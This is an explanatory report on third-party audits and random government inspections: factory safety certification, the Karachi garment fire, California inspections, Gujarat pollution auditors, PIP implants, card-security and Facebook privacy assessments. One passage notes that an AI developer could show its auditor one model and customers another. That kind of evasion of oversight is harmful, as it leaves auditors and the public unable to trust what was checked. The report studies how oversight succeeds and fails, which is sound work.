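Many factories pay a private firm to certify how they manage safety, and many also undergo government inspections they did not request. Researchers have counted injuries after both kinds of check, so this evidence depends less on paperwork than the evidence from the Abu Dhabi hospitals. Random government inspections reduced injuries for about five years. Certified workplaces also tend to have fewer injuries, partly because safer firms are more likely to seek a certificate. Neither set of studies found that passing made workplaces more dangerous.

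### What a certificate covers

A management-system standard sets out how a firm should run some part of its business. ISO 9001 deals with quality, ISO 14001 with environmental impact and OHSAS 18001 with health and safety. ISO 45001 began replacing OHSAS 18001 in 2018. These standards require procedures, such as naming the people in charge, keeping records and correcting faults. They do not set a maximum number of injuries, so a factory with a poor safety record can still qualify.

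*Waiting on ISO*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, describes OHSAS 18001 certification as proof to customers that a firm has a safety system that meets all the standard's requirements, and that an accredited outside registrar has audited it. The firm chooses and pays the registrar, which may make the registrar lenient.

A certificate usually lasts three years. The auditor reviews the firm's documents, then visits the site to see whether staff follow them. After issuing the certificate, the auditor returns at least once a year for a surveillance visit, which covers only part of the system, and carries out a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. A certified factory therefore has less time to let safety slip between visits than a hospital whose accreditor visits every three years. But the factory usually knows roughly when the auditor will come, so the model of scheduled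 inspections still predicts a period of weaker safety effort if safety is expensive enough.

### Safer firms, and firms that became safer

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so a large effect would have been surprising. The adopters were also far less likely to go out of business in the following years. They may have been better run from the start, in which case they might have become a little safer without the certificate.

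OHSAS 18001 provides a more direct test. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examined whether certified workplaces are safer, given that the standard requires only procedures. An earlier version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance*, combined records from some of the world's largest certification companies with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. According to Bureau Veritas, a company that sells certification, the study found that safer organisations were more likely to become certified and that certification then made workplaces safer. Both findings are useful to a customer looking for a safe supplier, but only the second concerns safety after certification.

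Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, followed 211 listed US manufacturers and compared their performance after certification with the performance expected without it. Here too, safety improved, and more so in firms with complex operations and closely linked steps, where a fault in one place can spread quickly.

Comparisons like these can mislead if a firm has to be safe to qualify. David Levine, an economist at Berkeley, gave an example in testimony to Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, 2012). The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs a voluntary programme that admits only workplaces with injury rates below their industry's average. Suppose 100 firms with average rates adopt the programme's methods, and the methods have no effect on injuries.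 Two years later, some of the firms will have below-average rates by chance, and only those can join. The members will look safer than average and will seem to have improved since they adopted the methods.

The same luck can later make firms look less careful, through regression to the mean. If the lucky firms joined with 7 injuries a year in an industry that averages 10, their injuries would rise by about 43% after they passed, even if no firm had changed how carefully it worked.

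### Certified on paper

Some firms obtain a certificate and then do little of what the standard requires. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how far to comply based on what their customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them, what penalties they expected from customers, and their own capabilities.

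Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that plants certified to ISO 14001 did not, as a group, have significantly better environmental performance than uncertified plants. Performance depended on how well certified plants implemented the standard. Ferron Vilchez (2016) explains that plants with low implementation had spent little time or money maintaining and updating their environmental management systems. Their environmental results did not differ significantly from those of plants that had never adopted the standard.

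Some of these plants may have tidied their records for the yearly visit and ignored the system in between, and others may never have taken it seriously. Either way, they ended up performing about as well as uncertified plants, which suggests that certification had no lasting effect on them. The study does not entirely rule out that certification led plants to slacken, because the neglectful plants might have been unusually clean beforehand and then slipped to the ordinary level.

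### The Ali Enterprises fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed nearly 300 workers, according to Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012). *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) puts the toll at more than 250. Twenty-two days before the fire, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, Social Accountability International's labour standard. *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012) reported that two inspectors had visited the factory, and that the certificate meant it had met the standard in nine areas, including health and safety.

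RINA, the Italian company that issued the certificate, stated that the factory had complied at the time of the audit, about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken after the fire appeared to show substantially different conditions (RINA, 2018). If so, the factory became much more dangerous soon after the audit, possibly because safety effort slackened. But RINA had an interest in this explanation, because the alternative was that its audit had failed. It said that it could not release the audit report for legal reasons.

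Other accounts suggest that the factory was unsafe before the day of the fire. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case* cites a computer simulation of how irregularities at the factory kept workers from escaping in time. A man who had worked there for five years told the Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on the days when auditors visited. In Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012*, Karamat Ali of a Pakistani labour research institute alleged that the exits and windows were sealed and that the factory stored chemicals in the basement. A manager can lock a door quickly, so a sealed exit on the day of the fire does not show what the auditors would have found in July. The worker's account is more informative because it describes a repeated practice, but it is one man's recollection, published by an organisation that campaigns for garment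 workers.

KiK, the German retailer that was the factory's main customer, says in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent third party had earlier audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire-safety problems remained. If the worker is right, the factory may have prepared for those audits too.

People in Pakistan disputed for years whether the fire was sabotage. In 2020 a Karachi court convicted two men of starting it deliberately. However, arson does not explain why so many workers were unable to get out.

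When a factory has a serious fire soon after passing an audit, the timing alone makes a missed hazard a more likely cause than later carelessness. In a hypothetical group of 100 factories that have just passed an audit, ten have a serious fire hazard that the auditor overlooked. Another ten grow careless at various times over the next year and create an equally serious one. Soon after the audit, all ten overlooked hazards are present, but few of the new ones are.

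| Period after the audit | Exposure to missed hazards | Exposure to hazards from later carelessness | Chance that a fire involved a missed hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two months | 20 factory-months | about 1.7 factory-months | 92% |
| Whole year | 120 factory-months | 60 factory-months | 67% |

A factory-month is one factory operating with a hazard for one month. The ten missed hazards endanger workers from the first day. After two months, fewer than two factories have developed new hazards through carelessness, on average a month earlier. A fire in the first two months is therefore about twelve times as likely to involve a missed hazard as a new one, compared with twice as likely over the whole year.

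The figures are invented, and the early gap would be smaller if most careless factories relaxed as soon as the auditor left. But if a factory takes down its extinguishers the morning after the audit, and would have done so whatever the result, passing did not cause it to relax. This is an extreme case of fade-out, because the factory's effort rose for only a day before returning to normal.

Campaigners also argue, in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan*, that neither the owners nor KiK had an incentive to make the factory safer once it had been certified. Three weeks without that incentive are unlikely to have created the hazards, although they could have delayed repairs. The more plausible harm is that certificates and clean audits discouraged customers from checking for themselves. KiK said it had placed its orders in good faith. In that case, the customer became less careful,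 while the factory may have been as dangerous as before.

### California's random inspections

Inspectors usually visit workplaces that have had accidents or complaints, where injuries would tend to fall anyway because of regression to the mean. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect, which allowed a better comparison.

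In the study on which Levine testified, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 others. All belonged to single-site firms with at least ten employees. The researchers matched each inspected firm with one in the same industry and region, choosing the closest in number of employees if several were available. They compared how injuries changed in the two groups.

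They took their injury figures from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that OSHA requires employers to keep. Inspectors often tell firms to keep fuller logs, which can make injuries appear to rise after a visit. Levine points out that reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled in the late 1980s, after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.

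The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries a year than expected based on the comparison group, and their injury costs were 26% lower. The researchers found no sign that the inspections harmed the firms' business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms and 5.6% of the others had closed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found no significant effect on sales, employment or pay.

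Levine reports evidence that the reduction in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. By contrast, the extra alertness that seemed to save lives in American hospitals disappeared within weeks of the inspectors leaving. One possible reason is that some safety improvements need little further effort. A guard fitted to a machine, for example, keeps protecting workers even if managers think about safety less often. Safety effort may therefore have fallen during those five years, though probably not by enough to cancel the benefit.

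A single repair may have less lasting value for an AI developer than for a factory. A machine guard fits the same machine for years, but a filter for dangerous requests may need changing with each new model.

The money saved is much harder to estimate. Harvard's 2012 summary of the study puts the savings at about $355,000 per inspection in medical costs and lost earnings over five years. Levine's testimony, which used newer figures for the cost of injuries, puts them at about $230,000. Both estimates are rough, and Levine assumed that all injury costs fell by the same 26% as workers' compensation costs.

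The study was not quite a randomised trial. According to a review by the US Department of Labor, the researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew the inspected firms, so they built a comparison group from uninspected firms. Inspectors also had some discretion over which selected firms they visited, and some of the firms they left out may have ended up in the comparison group. The department rated the evidence as moderate. Injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which supports the comparison.

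### A larger lottery with a smaller effect

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme for which the full lottery was available. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, covers 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. OSHA had put them in the lottery because their injury rates were high, typically two to four times the national average.

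Workplaces drawn in the lottery had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than those not drawn, averaged over the inspection year and the next three. If inspections did nothing, a difference this large in either direction would occur about 7% of the time. The 3% understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces it drew and later inspected 24% of those it had not drawn. A simple correction for both raises the estimate to about 5%.

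The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), gives a larger estimate of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, or 9%. The longer period and a different treatment of the later inspections probably explain some of the increase. Both versions find a reduction, so the Californian result does not depend only on how the researchers chose their comparison group.

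Other research also links inspections to fewer injuries, but it is less reliable. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 12 studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces, with a margin of error from 3% to 43%. The studies' results varied widely, and most of the studies were observational. The two most recent, one of them the federal lottery study, together showed an 11% reduction.

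### Workplaces where the inspector found nothing

Like the Brazilian average, the averages from California and the federal lottery combine those that passed with those that failed.

Safety News Alert's *Study confirms safety inspections vary by inspector* reports that 37% of Cal/OSHA inspections ended without a violation. If that share also applied to the random inspections, and injuries did not change at the firms that passed, injuries at the other firms would have had to fall by 15% to produce the average fall of 9.4%. If injuries rose by 10% at the firms that passed, injuries at the others would have had to fall by 21%. Both are possible, so the average does not rule out that firms relaxed their safety effort somewhat after passing.

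Citations for some violations do seem to lead to large improvements. Safety+Health's *California's IIPP reduces injuries among cited employers* describes a study by the research institute RAND of firms cited for breaking rules on training workers, finding and fixing hazards, or investigating the causes of injuries. Injury rates at these firms fell by at least 20% in the two years after the inspection. But only 5% of inspections led to such citations. A 20% fall in 5% of cases lowers the average by one percentage point, which would explain only a small part of the 9.4%.

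Some inspectors found no violation in 17% of their inspections and others in 61%, according to Safety News Alert, so a firm's chance of passing depended partly on which inspector came. If passing made firms careless, injuries should have fallen less after visits by lenient inspectors. The study found that differences in inspection practice had little effect on later injuries. This is some evidence that passing does not make firms careless, though lenient inspectors may have visited different kinds of firms.

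Elsewhere, the inspector's response seems to matter more. Schubert and colleagues cite studies in which inspections worked better when they led to an order to correct something, and in which only high penalties improved safety. Similarly, taxpayers reported more income after an audit that found a mistake but changed little after one that did not. Nobody seems to have separately followed workplaces after inspections that found no violations, as researchers have done with taxpayers after clean audits.

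A firm may also improve only where it expects inspectors to look. Schubert and colleagues describe research in which companies that had broken safety rules in one American state later committed fewer violations there but more in other states. Another study found that inspecting one of a company's sites did not necessarily make its other sites safer.

### Why inspections may work without large fines

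The median total penalty after a Cal/OSHA inspection was $417, according to Safety News Alert. Most firms would hardly have noticed the cost, so the fines are unlikely to explain five years of fewer injuries. Some firms, however, may have feared larger penalties if inspectors returned and found the same fault.

Levine suggests that firms may also have improved because they fixed the problems behind their violations, learned something from the inspector or became more aware of safety. A private auditor could provide the same help without legal powers if it looks closely enough to find the problem and the firm acts on what it learns. Paper certificates and the Karachi fire show how either condition can fail.

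Government inspectors can also fall short. The California State Auditor more recently found that Cal/OSHA did not always document whether employers had removed the hazards it identified, and that 32% of its posts were vacant in 2023–24. The 9.4% reduction comes from inspections between 1996 and 2006, and an agency with too few staff to follow up on its findings might not achieve the same result.

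## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and the certified maker of PIP breast implants

Certified factories usually choose and pay their auditors and know when audits will happen. Either arrangement could weaken an audit's effect on later effort. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers randomly selected about half of a group of polluting plants, which then no longer chose or paid their own auditors. Their auditors reported far more truthfully, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. The case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows the danger of announcing audit dates. PIP filled breast implants with unapproved silicone for about nine years while a German auditor continued to certify it.

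### Audits that the plants paid for

Gujarat's High Court set up the state's audit system in 1996 because ordinary inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Plants that could pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. On paper the rules were strict. The same auditor could examine a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report.

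Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

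Industrialists also objected to the audit system. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), a group of them sued in 2005 to end the audits, complaining that the regulator had never acted on the reports. In 2010 the High Court ruled against them and ordered the regulator to act on the auditors' findings.

To check the auditors, Duflo and colleagues sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat some of the measurements without warning. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust from their boilers, and they put 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found only 41% within the limit and 19% in the band. Because plants could buy a passing report, the audits gave them no reason to cut their emissions.

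### Auditors assigned at random

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and ran for two years, 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
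- Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and always unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The table compares auditors' and engineers' measurements of the same pollutants at the same plants near the end of the second year. The figures for the new system are approximate because they come from the study's statistical estimates.

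| Readings within the legal limit | According to auditors | According to engineers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus probably had its own effect, because auditors under the new system reported noticeably more pollution as soon as it began, even though the plants they audited seem to have been getting cleaner.

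### Which plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups, including those that had never filed an audit report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, with a confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.41. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%.

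Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. Air pollution fell by only 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the overall reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had exceeded the limits before.

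The share of readings within the legal limit rose by 2.7 percentage points, again too little to distinguish from chance. Most of the plants that cut their pollution had been so far above the limit that they remained above it. The two systems hardly differed across the lowest three-quarters of pollution readings, but they differed by more than half a standard deviation near the highest readings.

The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. It rarely took severe action over small violations, and a plant slightly over the limit could expect a letter. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where plants emitted up to 1.5 times the limit, compared with more than 70% of cases where they emitted more than ten times the limit. The threat of a truthful report therefore gave plants in the worst group a strong reason to spend money on cleaning their waste water.

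Truthful audits therefore increased effort where a bad report would have serious consequences. The auditors could not punish anyone, but they gave the regulator information it had lacked, and the plants had good reason to believe the regulator would use it.

The experiment provides less evidence about what happens after an audit ends. Every plant was supposed to be audited, so the experiment compares honest audits with dishonest ones and has no unaudited group to show whether plants slackened after passing. Six months after the auditors' last visit, plants under the new system were still cleaner than those under the old one, though the benefit may have begun to fade. Their compliance was about 6 percentage points higher in the final audit season and 2.7 points higher at the later check. Neither figure is precise, and the researchers sampled different plants each time, so the drop may not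 be real.

There is also no sign that plants made less effort to control pollution after an honest auditor found them within the limits. If many had, pollution should have risen among the cleaner plants, but it barely changed. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small rise.

### Extra inspections at random

Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither the regulator nor the auditor a say in who audits whom. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. The rules also allow auditors to take on audits assigned by the company behind a project, which seems hard to reconcile with random assignment. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India will still need a common pool for fees so that companies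 do not pay their auditors directly. The question of how to pay auditors also arises for AI audits.

In Gujarat, choosing plants at random for extra inspections worked less well than assigning auditors at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of 960 plants that doubled the rate of government inspections at some of them and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

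Duflo and colleagues blame poor targeting. Left to itself, the regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In the researchers' simulations, inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This fits the pattern of penalties, since a random visit will often reach a plant with little to fear from the result. The inspection models' case for random timing concerns when to visit a given firm and doesn't imply that a regulator should visit every firm equally often.

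An honest auditor may also see a plant when it is polluting less than usual. Under both of Gujarat's audit systems, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters for the day and switch them off afterwards. The unannounced rechecks offered some protection. If the engineers found much more pollution, the auditor's reading would look inaccurate and the auditor could lose part of the fee. This gave auditors a financial reason to object to staged visits, whereas PIP's auditor had no such reason.

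### Nine years of unapproved silicone

Before a company can sell breast implants in the European Union, a notified body has to assess the implants or how the company makes them. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that a national government has approved for this work. The manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body.

PIP, a French company founded in 1991, appointed the German company TÜV Rheinland, which in 1997 approved PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking implants. The approval allowed PIP to use the CE mark, Europe's sign that a product meets the legal requirements. According to the Spanish news agency EFE, the approval opened markets in more than 60 countries.

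From 2001, PIP filled implants with a cheap industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use and made them more likely to rupture. W Radio's *Justicia de Francia ordena indemnizar a 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* (2026) reports that the company sold nearly half a million of the defective implants by 2010 and exported 84% of its output.

TÜV Rheinland's auditors kept visiting during these years but announced their visits beforehand. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted to police that he had told staff to hide the unapproved silicone from the auditors. The auditors saw approved gel and matching documents, and did not test the implants.

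The fraud ended in March 2010. Surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures, and inspectors from the French medical-products agency found the industrial silicone at the factory. PIP soon went out of business, and a court sentenced Mas to four years in prison.

The company's purchase records might have exposed it much earlier. Nearly half a million implants in nine years is more than 50,000 a year. If each held 300 grams of gel, a plausible illustrative figure, PIP needed over 15 tonnes a year. An auditor who found invoices for only a few tonnes of approved gel would have had to ask what filled the rest of the implants. A dishonest firm can forge an invoice, but making the supplier's own sales records match it is harder.

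### What the courts expected of the auditor

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received PIP implants, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. According to the barristers' chambers Brick Court Chambers, she argued that inspecting delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the unapproved silicone.

In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but had to act when there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. According to the law firm Bristows, the judges allowed notified bodies some discretion over how to work, provided they acted with due diligence. *Defective medical devices* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) explains that national courts had to decide whether a patient could claim compensation.

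Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. In France, the Court of Cassation confirmed in May 2023 that TÜV Rheinland was liable because it had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. In January 2026 a court in Toulon ordered it to pay between €6,000 and €47,000 to each of 371 women, most of them British. The women's lawyer expects further decisions over the next two years, according to EFE.

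Liability gives auditors a reason to look harder, but the French awards came almost 16 years after the fraud ended. In Gujarat's second year, an inaccurate auditor could lose up to 17,500 rupees on each audit. This was a small sum compared with the French awards, but poor work lowered the auditor's pay immediately.

### Slack after a pass, or planned fraud

PIP passed its first audit in 1997 and switched to industrial silicone in 2001, but the switch counts as slack only if passing caused it. Industrial silicone was cheaper whether or not an auditor had approved the company. PIP's staff also hid materials before visits on instructions from senior management, which they would have had no reason to do if they had merely grown careless.

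PIP's conduct is better described as planned fraud. The auditors missed this existing fraud on each visit after 2001, and any improvement in PIP's honesty lasted no longer than the visit. Similarly, the Karachi garment factory put up fire extinguishers only when auditors came, according to one worker.

Passing audits may still have contributed in two ways. By 2001, PIP's managers had dealt with TÜV Rheinland's auditors for several years and had probably learned what the auditors did not check. If that knowledge encouraged the switch, the fraud was partly a response to passing earlier audits. The CE mark also made the fraud more profitable by giving PIP access to foreign customers who could not examine the gel themselves. That access would have increased the number of women harmed even if it did not influence Mas's decision to cheat.

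Paying TÜV Rheinland from a central pool would not necessarily have exposed PIP's fraud. The Gujarat reform dealt with auditors who knew, or did not care, that their reports were false, whereas PIP set out to deceive its auditor. Even an independent auditor could have been deceived if it announced its visit and looked only at what the company presented. An AI developer could similarly give its auditor one version of a model and its customers another, so the auditor would need a way to check that the two were the same.

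### Surprise visits to device makers

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013) responded to this weakness by asking notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced. According to the trade publication MedTech Intelligence, at least two auditors should arrive without notice at least once every three years, stay for a day or more, and come more often if the device is high-risk. The reform made audits less predictable, but it did not make auditors financially independent, because the manufacturer pays for the visit.

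The surprise visits were in addition to scheduled audits. BSI, a British notified body, told customers in *Unannounced Audit* that it had to visit all the manufacturers it certified and, where appropriate, their critical subcontractors and crucial suppliers. Notified bodies also wrote joint guidance on testing products during these visits. A surprise inspection of paperwork alone might not have caught PIP.

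On the same day as the recommendation, the European Commission tightened supervision of the auditors. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 920/2013* (2013) requires national authorities to review samples of a notified body's files and watch some of its audits. These checks resemble the rechecks in Gujarat, except that auditors who know an official is watching may be more careful than usual.

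In its 2017 Schmitt ruling, the European court found that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections under the old law. Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported that the ruling left it uncertain whether they still needed to make them. The EU's new Medical Device Regulation, adopted that spring and in force for most purposes since 2021, made these inspections compulsory for devices like PIP's, though the minimum is only one every five years.

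Five years between surprise visits is a long interval for deterring fraud. Suppose that each visit has a 50% chance of uncovering a scheme like PIP's. A notified body that visits every three years makes three surprise visits in nine years, which gives it an 88% chance of uncovering the scheme. A body that keeps to the five-year minimum may make only one visit in that time, which leaves the chance at 50%. A manufacturer that expects only the minimum may also feel safe for years after a surprise visit, so the visits would no longer be unpredictable in the way the inspection models require.

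Nobody seems to have measured whether the European rules made manufacturers more careful. The changes applied to the whole industry at about the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group, and reports of faulty implants may have increased after the scandal only because surgeons were paying more attention. The Danish hospital trial found no more problems in surprise surveys than in announced ones, but it is of limited help here because a hospital can't easily hide weak routines from an inspector, even with notice, whereas PIP could pass an announced inspection by putting away the silicone.

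## Software and online companies under yearly outside assessment

Unlike a breast implant, which leaves the factory in its final form, a software product may change many times between audits. An audit's conclusion can therefore go out of date even if the company works as hard as ever, which makes a drop in effort harder to recognise. Companies that handle card payments, Facebook under an order from an American regulator, and the largest online platforms in the European Union have all gone through repeated outside assessments.

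In one large series of checks, most companies that handle payment cards fell out of full compliance within a year of passing, but nobody has shown that passing was the cause. Facebook's best-known privacy failure resulted from a practice that began before its first assessment. In the EU, some platforms' grades fell between the first and second years, but more platforms' grades rose. One platform got rid of its worst grades by changing its auditor.

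### Card security between yearly checks

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to businesses that store or process card details. Its 12 main requirements include protecting stored data and regularly testing security systems. Larger businesses typically hire a qualified assessor every year to check a sample of their sites, devices and systems. A company that falls short can fix the gaps and then pass. The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the standard, leaves enforcement to others, as its chief technology officer notes in *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018).

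The American telecoms company Verizon sells these assessments and has published results from its clients for years. According to its *80 Percent of Businesses Fail Interim PCI Compliance Assessment* (2015), only 29% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing.

Verizon also reports how many companies are fully compliant at an interim assessment. Digital Transactions, a payments trade magazine, describes this as an assessment between the annual ones.

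| Year of assessment | Fully compliant at the interim check |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 7.5% |
| 2013 | 11.1% |
| 2014 | 20% |
| 2015 | 48.4% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.5% |
| 2020 | 43.3% |

The 2020 figure represents 75 of 173 organisations, according to Verizon's *Methodology*. It is unclear how the figures for the early years were defined. In eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014), a Verizon manager describes the 11% for 2013 as the share that complied at their first assessment. If he was right, the figure is weak evidence about whether companies fall out of compliance after passing, because many of them may not have passed yet.

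Verizon's sample isn't random. Violino (2015) describes it as large multinational firms in more than 30 countries, assessed by Verizon's own staff. Verizon also sells help with compliance, which gives it a commercial reason to publicise how often companies lose it. The mix of clients changes from year to year, and the Asia-Pacific share rose significantly in 2020. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported that 77.8% of Asia-Pacific companies in the 2018 report were fully compliant, compared with 52.5% overall. If the other regions averaged 45%, a ten-point rise in the Asia-Pacific share would lift the overall figure by about three points without any company changing its behaviour.

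### Why companies drop out of compliance

Full compliance is an all-or-nothing score, so a company could lose it through one late software update. Each company in the 2020 sample had 448 controls to keep in place. If each control independently had a 99.8% chance of being in place on the day of the check, only 41% of companies would have all of them.

Many failures were larger than that, however. Network Computing's *Most Organizations Fall Short On PCI DSS, Verizon Reports* (2011) reported that about one in five of Verizon's clients were fully compliant in their assessor's initial report. The others passed about 80% of the tests on average, so they had many gaps to close. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) found that companies failing the interim check were missing more controls in 2016 than in 2015, even though fewer companies failed.

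Of the companies in the 71% that lost full compliance within a year, some presumably let their controls lapse. Others kept up the same effort but fell out of compliance because they added a server or lost the person who ran the tests. At others, the first assessor may have sampled only the better sites and the next assessor sampled different ones. Digital Transactions reports Verizon's warning that a pass shows only that the company could demonstrate compliance at that moment, for the sample the assessor checked.

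Verizon's figures cannot show how much of this was slack after a pass, because they include no unassessed companies. The closest available comparison is with companies at the assessor's initial report, when one in five complied. That share is lower than the 29% still compliant some months after passing, which fits fade-out better than slack. But the two figures come from different years, and some companies in the initial-report group had probably passed an assessment before.

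Verizon's best argument for the standard comes from breaches. Of the nearly 300 organisations whose card-data breaches it investigated between 2010 and 2016, none was fully compliant at the time of the breach. The difference in compliance between these organisations and Verizon's clients in general is too large to be chance. Part of it could still come from how investigators work, since after a theft they know there was a security flaw and keep looking until they find it. Finding a flaw also doesn't show whether it existed when the company last passed its assessment.

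### The Target breach

The dispute over Target, an American retailer, centred on that question. In late 2013, thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from its shops. Target's chief executive said the company had been certified under PCI DSS in September. The thieves entered its network in mid-November, using a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and collected card data from late November until mid-December.

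Target may have complied in September and lapsed within about ten weeks, or it may never have complied and the assessor missed the weakness. Two banks took the second view and sued both Target and Trustwave, the security firm they said had assessed it, but soon dropped their claims.

The thieves' route supports the second view. US Senate committee staff concluded in a March 2014 report that Target had apparently failed to isolate its most sensitive systems, since the thieves could move from the part of the network used by contractors to the part that handled cards. Companies rarely redesign a network in ten weeks, especially before Christmas, so the weakness had probably been there in September. The assessor may also have judged that the contractors' system fell outside the assessment. The PCI Security Standards Council acknowledges that some breaches begin in systems that nobody evaluated,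 and gives a wireless network as an example.

Target's staff also failed to act in time when its security software raised alarms about the thieves' programs at the end of November. One would expect this kind of failure from a company that had relaxed, but there is no evidence that passing the September assessment caused it. The breach may have resulted from an old fault that an assessor missed and an ordinary mistake by staff.

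### Facebook's assessments every two years

In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Facebook of misleading its users. It alleged, among other things, that information users had limited to friends was still shared with the apps those friends used. Facebook settled, and an order in August 2012 required it to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an independent professional assess the programme every two years, after an initial assessment in 2013.

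Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC to carry out its assessments, which became public in 2018, partly through requests by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group. For the two years to February 2015, PwC (2018) concluded that Facebook had a comprehensive privacy programme and that its controls were working effectively enough. In its assessment of the next two years, PwC added that the controls gave "reasonable assurance" of protecting the information the order covered.

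In March 2018, journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Most had never used the personality quiz that collected the data, but had a friend who did. EPIC puts the number at up to 87 million and dates the collection to 2014–2016. The Star's *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period* (2018) reported that PwC, Facebook's outside assessor, had approved the company's privacy practices in the period when the leak occurred.

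| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2011 | The FTC accuses Facebook of sharing restricted information with friends' apps |
| August 2012 | The order takes effect |
| April 2013 | First assessment due |
| 2014–2016 | Cambridge Analytica collects the data |
| February 2015 | End of the second assessment period, which PwC clears |
| February 2017 | End of the third assessment period, which PwC clears |
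| March 2018 | The affair becomes public |
| July 2019 | The FTC announces a $5 billion penalty and a new order |

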